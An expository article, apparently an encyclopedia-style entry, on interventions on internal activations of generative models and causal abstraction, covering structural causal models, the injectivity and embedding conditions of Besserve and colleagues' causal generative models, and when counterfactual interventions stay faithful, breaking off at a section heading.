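# Interventions on internal variables in generative models, and causal abstraction

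## Generative models, hidden activations and interventions

A generative model is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that produces new examples of some kind of data, such as photographs of faces or passages of text. It starts from random numbers and computes thousands or billions of intermediate values to reach the output. Researchers who want to know how a network does this often change some of the intermediate values, let the rest of the computation run as usual, and compare the result with what the network would otherwise have produced. Such a change is called an intervention. The mathematics of interventions comes from the study of cause and effect in statistics. It includes causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system.

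### From random numbers to an image

An image generator can be trained as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator classifies images as real photographs or generated ones, and training adjusts the generator until the discriminator does this badly. A variational autoencoder (VAE) instead pairs an encoder with a decoder. The encoder compresses each real image into a short list of numbers, with some random noise mixed in, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. After training, the decoder can turn a new random list into a new image.

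Either way, a function remains after training. The list of random numbers is its latent input, and the same latent input always gives the same image. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) studies, among other models, a face generator that takes 128 latent numbers and returns a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the output is 12,288 numbers. The generator can therefore produce only a very small fraction of the pictures that would fit on the same grid.

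The function works in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer that receives the list *a* returns σ(*Wa* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights, *b* holds the constants, and σ is the non-linear function. Training sets *W* and *b*. The numbers a layer returns are its activations.

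Networks for images arrange their activations in channels. A channel is a grid with one activation for each region of the picture. All positions on the grid share the same weights, so the channel responds to the same kind of pattern wherever it occurs. In the face generator just described, the grids grow from 8 by 8 to 64 by 64 towards the output, while the number of channels falls from 64 to the three colours of the finished picture. An internal variable is any activation or group of activations that someone chooses to treat as a unit, often a whole channel.

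*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) splits a generator into two parts at one layer. If *z* is the latent input, *r* is all the activations of that layer and *x* is the image, then *r* = *h*(*z*) and *x* = *f*(*r*). The latent input affects the image only through *r*, so *r* must contain everything the later layers need to draw a tree or a door. The formulas don't show whether that information is in one channel, in twenty, or spread across all 512. Some newer designs are harder to split this way. BigGAN, which Besserve and colleagues also studied, feeds the latent input directly into each of its blocks, so no single layer contains all the information that determines the image.

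Other generative models fit the same scheme with small changes. A diffusion model starts from an image of pure noise and removes a little of the noise at each of many steps. Its latent input is the starting noise plus any fresh noise added along the way. A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a random draw then picks one. Its latent input is the prompt plus the random draws.

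### A network is a causal model with known equations

The standard language for interventions is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give, it has four parts:

- exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
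- endogenous variables, whose values the model itself computes;
- one assignment per endogenous variable, that is, a function that computes it from other variables;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose assignment uses it. If the graph has no cycles, the values of the exogenous variables determine the values of all the other variables.

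Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice. The dice are exogenous, *X* is their sum and *Y* their difference. Someone who sees that *X* is 2 can be certain that *Y* is 0, since both dice must show a one. Without that information, the chance is one in six. If someone instead ignores the dice and writes down 2 for the sum, this replaces the assignment for *X* with a constant and leaves the assignment for *Y* alone, so the chance that *Y* is 0 stays at one in six. Observing one variable can therefore tell us about another even when setting the first has no effect on the second.

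A feed-forward network, whose layers run in a single direction, already meets the definition. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, state this as a proposition and call the interpretation trivial. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so they first remove the loops by unfolding it into one copy per time step. In Bleher's *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), inputs are exogenous variables, activations are endogenous variables, and the weights, constants and non-linear functions make up the assignments. In a generator, the latent inputs are the exogenous variables.

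Readers who come from statistics may find it odd where randomness enters a generative model. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the usual assignment as *X*ᵢ := *f*ᵢ(**PA**ᵢ, *U*ᵢ), where **PA**ᵢ stands for the variables with arrows into *X*ᵢ and *U*ᵢ is a noise term specific to *X*ᵢ. In a typical generator, however, all the randomness enters at the start and the remaining computation is deterministic. Where a network does add noise midway, as diffusion models do, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give the graph an extra exogenous node for each source of noise.

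McGrath and colleagues limit their claim to the network's own computation. An arrow from a channel to some pixels describes how the program works, which leaves open whether the network has learned anything about causes and effects among the trees and churches in its training pictures.

### Hard and soft interventions

A network small enough to compute by hand shows what an intervention does. Let the latent inputs be *z*₁ and *z*₂, and let the assignments be

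- *h*₁ := max(0, *z*₁ + *z*₂)
- *h*₂ := max(0, *z*₁ − *z*₂)
- *y* := *h*₁ + 2*h*₂

With *z*₁ = 3 and *z*₂ = 1, the activations are 4 and 2 and the output is 8.

A hard intervention fixes a variable at a value. For example, setting *h*₂ to 0 lowers the output to 4. The fixed value replaces the usual assignment for *h*₂, so the variables that fed into *h*₂ no longer affect it. With *z*₁ = 5 and *z*₂ = 1, *h*₂ would normally be 4, but under the intervention it is still 0. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrows into *h*₂ and leaves the arrows out of it.

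A soft intervention replaces the mechanism and may leave the variable dependent on its old causes. Suppose the new mechanism sets *h*₂ to half its old value. The first latent input now gives *h*₂ = 1 and an output of 6, and the second gives *h*₂ = 2 and an output of 10 instead of 14. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat the hard intervention as a special case of the soft one in *Causal Abstraction* (2025), since the new mechanism can be a constant.

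Bau and colleagues used both hard and soft interventions on their image generators. The hard intervention forced chosen channels to zero. To choose these channels, they used a soft intervention that scaled down every channel by its own factor between 0 and 1, and they adjusted the factors to get the largest effect on the objects in the picture.

### Three questions about one picture

Some of those generators produced pictures of churches, often with trees beside them. Suppose a channel tends to be active exactly where the trees are. Three questions about this channel are easy to confuse.

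Bau and colleagues used a separate program to mark the tree regions in many generated pictures, then measured how much each channel's active region overlapped with them. This shows association through observation alone. The overlap can be large even if the channel has no effect on trees, because the channel and the trees both depend on the same latent input, just as the sum and the difference depend on the same dice.

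To find how switching the channel off affects church pictures in general, one intervenes on the channel and averages the effect over latent inputs. Bau and colleagues forced sets of channels on and off across many pictures and compared how much tree the pictures contained. Setting enough of the right channels to zero removed most of the trees and left the buildings.

One can also ask what a particular picture would have looked like with the channels set to zero. This is a counterfactual, meaning the output the model would have given for the same latent input under an intervention. In Bleher's description, one computes a counterfactual by inferring the exogenous values behind the case at hand (abduction), changing the chosen variables (action), and recomputing everything downstream (prediction). If the experimenter generated the picture, abduction requires no work because the latent input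 is already known. For a picture from elsewhere, the experimenter has to invert the generator to find the latent input. This gives a single answer only if different latent inputs always produce different pictures, a requirement that Besserve and colleagues add separately to their basic definition of a causal generative model.

The last two questions differ in how much one holds fixed. Schölkopf and colleagues describe them as ends of a continuum. The question is a plain intervention when nothing is known about the noise terms and a counterfactual when all of them are known. Partial information gives a question in between.

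Counterfactuals also depend on more details of a model than averages do. Let *X* be 0 or 1, and let *U* be a fair coin flip, also 0 or 1. In one model, *Y* equals *U*. In another, *Y* equals *U* when *X* is 0 and the opposite of *U* when *X* is 1. Whatever value an experimenter gives *X*, *Y* is 1 half the time in both models, so no experiment of this kind can tell them apart. Their equations still give different answers to a counterfactual question. Suppose *X* was 0 and *Y* was 1. If *X* had been 1, *Y* would still have been 1 in the first model but 0 in the second.

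### What such interventions are supposed to tell us

Using interventions to explain a generator raises the questions of when its internal variables determine the output and which of them one can change separately from the rest.

In a generator like the one Bau and colleagues split in two, the activations of a single layer determine the image, but changing them separately is harder. All the channels of a layer are computed from the same latent input, so their values vary together. Setting one channel to zero while its neighbours keep their usual values may create a combination that no latent input produces, and Bleher raises this worry about setting activations to zero. Besserve and colleagues see two possible results when the original model could not have generated the output. The image may be spoiled because later layers receive values far outside their normal range, or it may be sensible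 but of a kind absent from the training data. An intervention can also have very little effect. When Bau and colleagues forced the channels for doors on in the middle of a building, a door appeared in a matching style, but the same change in the sky produced no door.

The other question, which is harder still, is when the success of such changes shows that the network carries out some simpler computation. The Stanford AI Lab gives the toy example of a network that adds three numbers without error. It might add the first two and then add the third, or it might do something else. Its outputs cannot show which, since every correct method gives the same total, but an intervention might. If some group of activations represents the sum of the first two numbers, then on the inputs 1, 3 and 5, replacing the activations for 4 with those for 9 should make the network output 14. One such result is evidence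 that the network computes this intermediate sum. The theory of causal abstraction addresses how many such results are needed and how much freedom is allowed in choosing the activations.

### Why these questions are testable in a network

People ask similar questions about brains and economies, but they usually have to accept weaker answers. Nobody has the equations for these systems, so causal inferences about them depend heavily on assumptions. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, puts special emphasis on the assumptions that underlie all causal inferences.

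An invented medical case from Bareinboim and colleagues shows what observational data, and even randomized trials, can miss. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Doctors mostly give a drug to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant patients have. Among those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others, so the drug looks excellent. Yet if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug harms patients without resistance, but the raw comparison hides this because so many of the treated patients are resistant. A randomized trial would reveal the harm. But it could not determine how many of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug, which is about 2% in the model, because nobody can bring these patients back and treat them.

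Anyone who holds a network's weights can store the latent input, change one activation, and run the same case again with everything else exactly as it was. Nobody can rerun last year's economy with every other shock unchanged, or return a brain to the state it was in a second ago. According to McGrath and colleagues, the experimenter has complete certainty about the causal model down to individual parameters, can carry out long chains of interventions quickly, and can access the value of every variable at once. Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about the structure of a network can be held to a stricter standard of experimental refutation than claims about weather, brains or economies. That seems right, at least for claims precise enough to predict the result of an intervention.

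Researchers with access to a network's internals still have to decide which variables to study. A drug trial begins with quantities whose meaning is already clear, such as treatment and survival. In a network, as McGrath and colleagues point out, only the inputs and outputs have an obvious meaning, and researchers have yet to agree on whether the right unit is a neuron, a direction in the space of activations or an entire layer. Exact measurements can also mislead. When McGrath and colleagues knocked out one attention layer (a layer that moves information between positions in the text) in a language model with 7 billion parameters, a later layer often partly compensated by increasing its own contribution. The measured effect of the knockout was accurate, but it understated what the layer had been doing in the intact network.

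## When the output is fixed both by latent inputs and by internal variables

Only some sets of activations in a generator determine the finished image. Besserve and colleagues identify these sets by treating the generator as a restricted kind of structural causal model, which they call a causal generative model. Their conditions are strict, and real networks meet them to very different degrees.

### The causal generative model

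A causal generative model has three kinds of variable:

- latent inputs, each of which can take any value in a closed interval;
- internal variables, each with an assignment that computes it from latent inputs, other internal variables, or both;
- one output, with an assignment that computes it from internal variables.

All assignments are continuous and deterministic, and the graph has no cycles. The latent inputs are the only sources (nodes with no incoming arrows), and the output is the only sink (a node with no outgoing arrows).

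The latent inputs are the only sources, so any noise that enters partway through must count as a further latent input. Every internal variable has some path to the output because the output is the only sink, which excludes activations that the network computes but never uses. Requiring continuity is a weak restriction, since weighted sums and the usual non-linear functions are continuous.

Three toy generators make the conditions easy to check. Each draws *z*₁ and *z*₂ independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, sets *v*₁ := *z*₁, and returns the three numbers (*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₁ + *v*₂). They differ only in how they compute *v*₂:

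- SEPARATE: *v*₂ := 2*z*₂
- SHARED: *v*₂ := *z*₁ + *z*₂
- DEPENDENT: *v*₂ := 2*z*₂^(1 + *z*₁)

For *z*₁ = 0.5 and *z*₂ = 0.25, SEPARATE returns (0.5, 0.5, 1), SHARED returns (0.5, 0.75, 1.25) and DEPENDENT returns (0.5, 0.25, 0.75).

### Two maps to the same output

The latent map *g* takes each latent input *z* to an output, and the output range is the set of outputs it can produce. For a chosen set of internal variables, *v*(*z*) denotes the combination of values they take on latent input *z*. The joint internal range is the set of all combinations that some latent input produces. The internal map *f* takes each combination in that range to the output, so the latent map factors as *g*(*z*) = *f*(*v*(*z*)).

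The output can be written as a function of the chosen variables alone if they cut every path from the latent inputs to the output. The output depends on its parents in the graph. We can keep any parent that belongs to the chosen set, replace every other parent by its own assignment, and repeat with the parents this introduces. The process must stop because the graph has no cycles. It can never reach a latent input, because then there would be a path from that input to the output that avoids the chosen set, so the final formula contains only chosen variables.

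In the toy generators, *v*₁ and *v*₂ together form a cut, but *v*₁ alone does not, because *z*₂ still reaches the output through *v*₂. Besserve and colleagues call a cut with no unnecessary members a "layer". The ordinary layers of a plain feed-forward network fit this definition, but it also allows sets that mix variables from different depths.

A set of variables can determine the output in every normal run without being a cut, but the formula that predicts the output from them can then fail under intervention. For example, a generator might have one latent input *z*, two internal variables *v*₁ := *z* and *v*₂ := *z*, and the output *v*₁ + *v*₂. In every normal run the output equals 2*v*₁, so *v*₁ alone predicts it. But if *z* is 1 and someone sets *v*₁ to 0, the formula predicts 0 while the network returns 1, because *v*₂ is still 1. Anyone who plans to intervene therefore needs a cut,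 even if a smaller set predicts the output in normal runs.

### From an output back to its latent input

The values of the variables in a cut are enough to compute the output. Recovering those values from the output requires more than a cut, because different internal values can produce the same output. In the small network from the previous section, the latent inputs 3 and 1 gave an output of 8, and setting *h*₂ to 0 lowered it to 4. The latent inputs 4 and 4 also give 8, but *h*₂ is already 0 there, so the same intervention changes nothing. An output of 8 is therefore not enough to determine what the output would have been with *h*₂ set to 0.

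Besserve and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring both maps to be embeddings. An embedding is a continuous map that is injective (different inputs always give different outputs) and has a continuous inverse. A continuous inverse means that a tiny change to a picture within the output range corresponds to a tiny change in its latent input.

A continuous one-to-one map can lack a continuous inverse. Let a latent input *t* run from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and let the output be the point on a circle at an angle of 360*t* degrees. No two values of *t* give the same point, but 0 and 0.999 give nearby points, so the inverse jumps at the point where *t* = 0. Including *t* = 1 doesn't fix this, because 0 and 1 then give the same point and the map is no longer one-to-one.

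Including the endpoint makes the interval compact. A product of intervals is compact exactly when each interval is closed and bounded. This kind of jump cannot occur with a one-to-one map on a compact latent space. More generally, Proposition 4 of Besserve and colleagues shows that if the latent space is compact, the latent map and the internal map are both embeddings exactly when the latent map is one-to-one.

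Continuous maps take compact sets to compact sets, and compact sets in Euclidean space are closed. The latent map therefore takes closed sets to closed sets. Because it is also one-to-one, it has a continuous inverse. To show that the internal map is one-to-one, suppose two combinations in the joint internal range gave the same output. Each comes from some latent input, and those latent inputs would also share an output. Since the latent map is one-to-one, the latent inputs must be the same, and so the two combinations are the same. The joint internal range is also compact, because it is the continuous image of a compact set, so the same argument shows that the internal map has a continuous inverse.

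Proposition 4 does not cover the many generators that draw their latent inputs from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, because that distribution has no upper or lower limit. Such a generator can be one-to-one and still fail to be an embedding, because its output may approach the output for *z* = 0 as *z* grows without limit, without ever reaching it. Besserve and colleagues propose restricting each latent input to a closed interval that covers most of the probability, and argue that the restricted model approximates the original for most samples. The interval has to widen as the number of latent inputs grows. With 128 latent inputs, all of them fall between −3 and 3 in only about 71% of samples, but between −4 and 4 in more than 99%.

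Some image generators already run with a bounded latent space, for unrelated reasons. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, which introduced BigGAN, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) redraw any latent number beyond a chosen threshold. This truncation improves individual images but reduces their variety. Tight thresholds are risky, and some of their larger models produced saturated images under truncation. But any finite threshold provides the boundedness that Proposition 4 requires, so a loose one is enough. Truncation doesn't establish that the latent map is one-to-one, which is usually much harder to show.

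### The joint internal range

In all three toy generators, *v*₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and *v*₂ from 0 to 2. The generators differ in which pairs of values can occur together.

In SEPARATE, each internal variable has its own latent input, so any value of *v*₁ can occur with any value of *v*₂. The joint internal range is the full rectangle, which has area 2.

In SHARED, fixing *v*₁ also fixes *z*₁, so *v*₂ = *v*₁ + *z*₂ can only range from *v*₁ to *v*₁ + 1. This interval moves up as *v*₁ increases, tracing out a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). Its area is 1, so half of the rectangle is unreachable.

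In DEPENDENT, *z*₁ affects both variables, as it does in SHARED, but the joint internal range is the same rectangle as in SEPARATE. For any fixed *v*₁, the power *z*₂^(1 + *v*₁) rises from 0 to 1 as *z*₂ does, so *v*₂ covers everything from 0 to 2. The dependence appears only in how often values occur. For example, *v*₂ is below 0.5 in 25% of samples when *v*₁ is 0, and in 50% when *v*₁ is 1.

All three generators satisfy Proposition 4. The first two output numbers are *v*₁ and *v*₂, and *z*₁ equals *v*₁. The latent input *z*₂ is *v*₂/2 in SEPARATE, *v*₂ − *v*₁ in SHARED and (*v*₂/2)^(1/(1 + *v*₁)) in DEPENDENT. So being embedded does not determine the shape of the joint internal range. Besserve and colleagues expect a real generator's joint internal range to be smaller than the set of all combinations of individually possible values, as in SHARED, and hard to describe.

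The later part of a network accepts any activation values. Given *v*₁ = 1 and *v*₂ = 0, the last step of SHARED returns (1, 0, 1), although no latent input produces that pair. The internal map is undefined there because its domain is the joint internal range. Besserve and colleagues therefore distinguish the internal map from the network's function. The two functions agree on the joint internal range, but beyond it the network's function need not be one-to-one, and its outputs may fall outside the output range. Proposition 4 therefore gives no guarantee once an intervention leaves the joint internal range, and whether the outputs remain ones the model could have generated (faithfulness) needs a separate argument.

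A layer that must give some activations the same output can still give different outputs for all the activations that actually occur. In the face generator with 128 latent numbers, the final step goes from 16 channels to three and returns fewer numbers than it receives, so some possible activations must share an output. But the activations that actually occur form a set of at most 128 dimensions, and an output of 12,288 numbers has more than enough dimensions to keep them distinct.

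### Latent inputs that enter late

BigGAN feeds its latent input directly to later blocks, which breaks the cut condition for every ordinary layer except the last few. Brock and colleagues added these connections so that the latent input could influence features at different resolutions. BigGAN splits the latent input into chunks, one per resolution, and combines each chunk with a vector that encodes the image's class. A linear map turns the result into gains and biases, which rescale and shift a block's activations. BigGAN-deep, the version that Besserve and colleagues examined, uses the whole latent input in place of each chunk.

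One block's activations, together with the gains and biases of all later blocks, still form a cut. This set determines the image, but it is awkward to work with. If a researcher changes only the activations, the gains and biases keep their values from the original image, just as *v*₂ kept its old value in the example with one latent input.

StyleGAN2, another image generator, shows that late entry need not be a problem. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts. A mapping network turns the latent input into a style vector, and a synthesis network starts from a learned constant and uses the style vector at every layer. Every path from the latent input runs through the style vector, so that vector is a cut by itself if one ignores the fresh noise that the synthesis network adds at each layer. The definition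 requires counting this noise as a latent input, and then the style vector is no longer enough.

### Layers that lose information

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero, which discards their values. A layer of ReLUs can still be one-to-one if other units preserve what each one discards. For example, with a single input *z*, the pair max(0, *z*) and max(0, −*z*) determines *z*.

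*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) turns this into an exact condition for layers without added constants. For every input, the units whose weighted sums are not negative must together supply enough independent equations to solve for the input. Reversing the sign of an input swaps the active and inactive units, so each group must be sufficient by itself. A ReLU layer can therefore be one-to-one on all inputs only if it has at least twice as many outputs as inputs. If the weights are random Gaussian, the probability that a large layer is one-to-one tends to 0 when it has at most 3.3 times as many outputs as inputs, and to 1 when it has at least 10.5 times as many.

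DCGAN, the design of one of the face generators that Besserve and colleagues studied, does poorly by this standard. Puthawala and colleagues point out that several of its layers only double the dimension, and a layer that exactly doubles it meets the standard only if its weights come in opposed pairs, as in the example with *z* and −*z*. They built a version with this structure and trained a second network to recover the latent inputs from the images. Image quality was similar to the ordinary DCGAN's, and the distribution of the recovered latent inputs was closer to the original one. This suggests that ordinary DCGANs merge some latent inputs, but the evidence is indirect because the paired design may just be easier to invert.

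A generator can be one-to-one even if some of its layers are not one-to-one on all possible inputs. ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, and a later layer only has to be one-to-one on the activations that earlier layers can produce. Early layers lack this flexibility because, as *Deep ReLU networks* (2024) notes, if a whole ReLU network is one-to-one, so is every initial stretch of its layers. If two latent inputs produce the same activations everywhere along a cut through the network, they also produce the same output.

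Some design choices avoid the problem. A leaky ReLU is one-to-one because it multiplies negative numbers by a small positive factor instead of removing them. *Reparameterized Sampling for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) describes combining such functions with non-degenerate affine layers as a mild sufficient condition for a one-to-one generator. But if the factor is close to zero, the inverse can greatly magnify small errors. Puthawala and colleagues show that batch normalization, which rescales activations to a standard range, is harmless after training because it then uses fixed averages. Layer normalization computes the average from each input instead. It is not one-to-one, because adding the same constant to all the activations leaves its result unchanged.

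Checking whether a trained network is one-to-one is hard. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that the problem is coNP-complete even for a single ReLU layer, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Their algorithm's worst-case running time grows with (*d* + 1)^*d* for *d* inputs, which is about 10^270 for 128 inputs. Deep networks are even harder to check. Testing sufficient conditions is more practical. Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, give numerical methods that can certify a layer as one-to-one on a bounded domain, which suits truncated latent inputs. A layer that fails such a test may still be one-to-one.

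### More latent inputs than the data need

Designers choose the number of latent inputs before training, usually without knowing how many independent ways the data vary. If they choose too many, the conditions of Proposition 4 conflict with the aim of matching the data. As *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) explains, the range of a differentiable one-to-one generator has the same dimension as its latent space. A generator with 512 latent inputs, trained on pictures that vary in only 50 ways, must therefore merge some latent inputs or produce variation that the data lack.

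In practice the surplus variation can be tiny. The output (*z*₁, *z*₂, 0.000001*z*₃) is one-to-one in three latent inputs, but it lies almost on a plane, and recovering *z*₃ multiplies any error in the last coordinate by a million. Networks tend to flatten their outputs in this way as they get deeper. *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) proves that the rank of a generator's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, limits the dimension of the output range and falls with depth.

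Choi and colleagues measured the effect in StyleGAN2's mapping network, which turns a latent input of 512 numbers into a style vector of the same size. At each point in latent space, they ranked the directions by how much a small step changes the style vector. The 150th direction had about 0.5% of the effect of the strongest, and the weakest had about a billionth, which is too little for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to register reliably.

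Besserve and colleagues also moved style vectors a fixed distance along each of the corresponding output directions and searched for a latent input that would produce each result. The remaining error grew steadily from the strongest directions to the weakest. The joint internal range of the style vector is thus wide in some directions and very thin in others. Many latent inputs give practically the same style vector, even if the mapping network is one-to-one in exact arithmetic. They suggest using fewer latent inputs before training, or restricting them to a subset afterwards. They also conjecture that their theory could drop the one-to-one requirement if counterfactuals were allowed to have several answers.

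### Prompts as latent inputs

The best evidence for one-to-one maps in large networks comes from language models. A prompt is a sequence of tokens rather than a point in a product of intervals, so the definition of a causal generative model does not strictly apply. But there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and every one-to-one map on a finite set is an embedding.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token in transformers that process text from left to right, the usual design for language models. The distance between two prompts' activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of probability zero. For every pair of different prompts, they find weights that give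 different activations, which rules out the first possibility. Random initialization therefore avoids the probability-zero sets for all pairs with probability one, and a finite number of gradient descent steps does not move the weights into them.

They also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) in six models and found none. In a more targeted test, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

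The theorem applies to real numbers, but computers round them. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a state. Coarser rounding can make these collisions detectable in experiments. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits, which leaves the activations at a finer precision.

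What counts as the output also matters here. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from the final activations to the next-token probabilities, under the same assumptions. But the latent map from prompt and random draws to emitted text is not one-to-one, because many prompts lead to the answer "yes" and a small change in the random draw usually selects the same token.

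A state can identify the prompt without being a cut. Von Strauss extends the theorem to each layer separately, so even halfway through a transformer, the last token's activations almost surely determine the whole prompt and therefore the next-token probabilities. But later attention layers also use the activations at earlier positions, so if we replace only the last token's activations halfway through, the original prompt still influences the result through those positions.

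## Which internal variables can be changed on their own

An intervention can create a combination of internal values that never occurs in the network's normal runs, even if the changed variable is only given values it takes in those runs. Besserve and colleagues give a test for whether the generator could have produced the resulting outputs without the intervention. They also give a condition on groups of internal variables that guarantees that the outputs pass this test.

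### From an output to its counterfactual

Let *h* be a new assignment for a group of internal variables, either a constant or a function of the latent inputs. Besserve and colleagues call the resulting counterfactual for a single latent input a unit-level counterfactual, because statisticians call an individual case a "unit".

The counterfactual mapping takes an output *y* to *g*ₕ(*g*⁻¹(*y*)), where *g*ₕ is the latent map of the altered network. Besserve and colleagues define it only for embedded models because it requires inverting *g*.

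A counterfactual mapping is faithful if and only if it maps every output in the output range to an output in the same range.

In SHARED, the toy generator with *v*₂ := *z*₁ + *z*₂, setting *v*₂ to a value it normally takes can still move the output outside the output range. On the latent input (0, 0.5), the internal variables are 0 and 0.5, and the output is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Setting *v*₂ to 2, its value when both latent inputs are 1, changes the output to (0, 2, 2). SHARED could produce this output without the intervention only if *z*₁ = 0 and *z*₂ = 2, but *z*₂ is at most 1.

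The same replacement is harmless in SEPARATE, where *v*₂ := 2*z*₂. The latent input (0, 0.5) gives (0, 1, 1). Setting *v*₂ to 2 changes this to (0, 2, 2), which the latent input (0, 1) produces in a normal run. Any other constant between 0 and 2 would also be harmless.

In SHARED, the only safe constant for *v*₂ is 1. The possible values of *v*₂ run from *v*₁ to *v*₁ + 1, and a constant has to lie in this interval for every *v*₁. It must therefore be at least 1 when *v*₁ is 1, and at most 1 when *v*₁ is 0. Soft interventions are less restricted. For example, the assignment *v*₂ := *z*₁ + 1 sets *v*₂ to the highest value that *v*₁ allows, and it is faithful.

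The talk *A causal perspective on reliable and interpretable representation learning* (Besserve, 2024) illustrates this contrast with pictures. One intervention allows only sharks when the background is the sea, and another puts sharks everywhere. A generator trained on ordinary photographs could have produced all the results of the first intervention, but presumably not the sharks on dry land produced by the second.

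### Changes to latent inputs and changes to internal variables

Machine learning researchers call a representation "disentangled" if separate parts control separate properties of the data, such as an object's colour and position. Besserve and colleagues apply the word to transformations of the output instead. Let *T* be a continuous transformation that maps the output range into itself.

*T* is extrinsically disentangled if one can produce it by changing a single latent input and leaving the others as they were. It is intrinsically disentangled with respect to a group of internal variables if there is a change *T*′ to the internal values that alters only that group and satisfies

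*T*(*f*(*v*)) = *Y*(*T*′(*v*))

for every *v* in the joint internal range. Here *f* is the internal map, and *Y* is the later part of the network, which accepts any internal values. Transforming the finished output must give the same result as changing the group and letting the network finish.

The two notions give different results in DEPENDENT, where *v*₂ := 2*z*₂^(1 + *z*₁). The latent input (0, 0.5) gives internal values 0 and 1 and the output (0, 1, 1). Raising *z*₁ to 1 changes the output to (1, 0.5, 1.5). The second number changes too because *z*₁ appears in the exponent of *v*₂. Setting *v*₁ to 1 instead gives (1, 1, 2), which leaves the second number unchanged. DEPENDENT can produce this output without an intervention, but only from the latent input (1, 0.71), so both latent inputs have to change.

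Under the definition, *T*′ can depend on the variables it leaves unchanged. In SHARED, replacing *v*₂ with 2*v*₁ + 1 − *v*₂ flips it within the interval that *v*₁ allows. This counts as disentangled with respect to *v*₂, even though carrying it out requires knowing *v*₁.

### How much Proposition 1 proves

In the first part of Proposition 1, Besserve and colleagues state that, for continuous interventions on a group of variables in an embedded model, the counterfactual mapping is faithful if and only if it is intrinsically disentangled with respect to that group.

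One direction is immediate. A disentangled transformation takes the output range into itself by definition, and that is what faithfulness means.

To prove the other direction, we split the counterfactual mapping into three steps. We invert the internal map to recover the internal values from the output, overwrite the group with *h*, and run the rest of the network. For an output *f*(*v*), the first step returns *v*, so the result is *Y*(*T*′(*v*)) as required, where *T*′ is the overwriting step.

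This calculation doesn't use faithfulness, so the equation holds for every intervention, including the one that broke SHARED. Faithfulness is needed only because the definition of intrinsic disentanglement requires transformations to stay within the output range. The equivalence is therefore very nearly true by definition. It is useful for translating between the vocabularies of counterfactuals and disentanglement, but it doesn't help find a faithful intervention.

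The proof also assumes that overwriting the group does not change the other variables in the cut. This is true in an ordinary layer, where no unit feeds into another, but it can fail for a cut that includes variables at different depths. Suppose we rewire SHARED so that *v*₂ := *v*₁ + *z*₂. Every normal run still gives the same result, but setting *v*₁ to 0.5 also changes *v*₂, and the output is (0.5, 0.5 + *z*₂, 1 + *z*₂). This output is always in the output range, so the mapping is faithful, but it is not disentangled with respect to *v*₁, because no change to *v*₁ alone gives this result. For such cuts, the stated equivalence needs an extra condition.

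By the second part of the proposition, the mapping is faithful if *h* only uses values that the group takes in normal runs, and if the group and the remaining variables have no common latent ancestor, meaning that no latent input has a path to both.

Every set of values the group can take comes from some setting of the group's latent ancestors, and the same is true of the remaining variables. The two sets of ancestors don't overlap, and the latent space contains every combination of individually allowed latent inputs, so a single latent input can produce any values of the group together with any values of the remaining variables. Overwriting the group with values it can take therefore cannot move the variables outside their joint internal range.

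This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Take the generator from the previous section with a single latent input *z* between 0 and 1, internal variables *v*₁ := *z* and *v*₂ := *z*, and output *v*₁ + *v*₂. Although the two variables share their only ancestor and are always equal, setting *v*₁ to any constant between 0 and 1 is faithful, because the output stays between 0 and 2, the generator's original range. For example, *z* = 1 with *v*₁ set to 0 gives an output of 1, which the unmodified generator produces at *z* = 0.5.

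Faithfulness tests check outputs, so they can miss internal states that never occur in a normal run. In larger networks, such states can activate normally inactive units, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways.

### Modular groups

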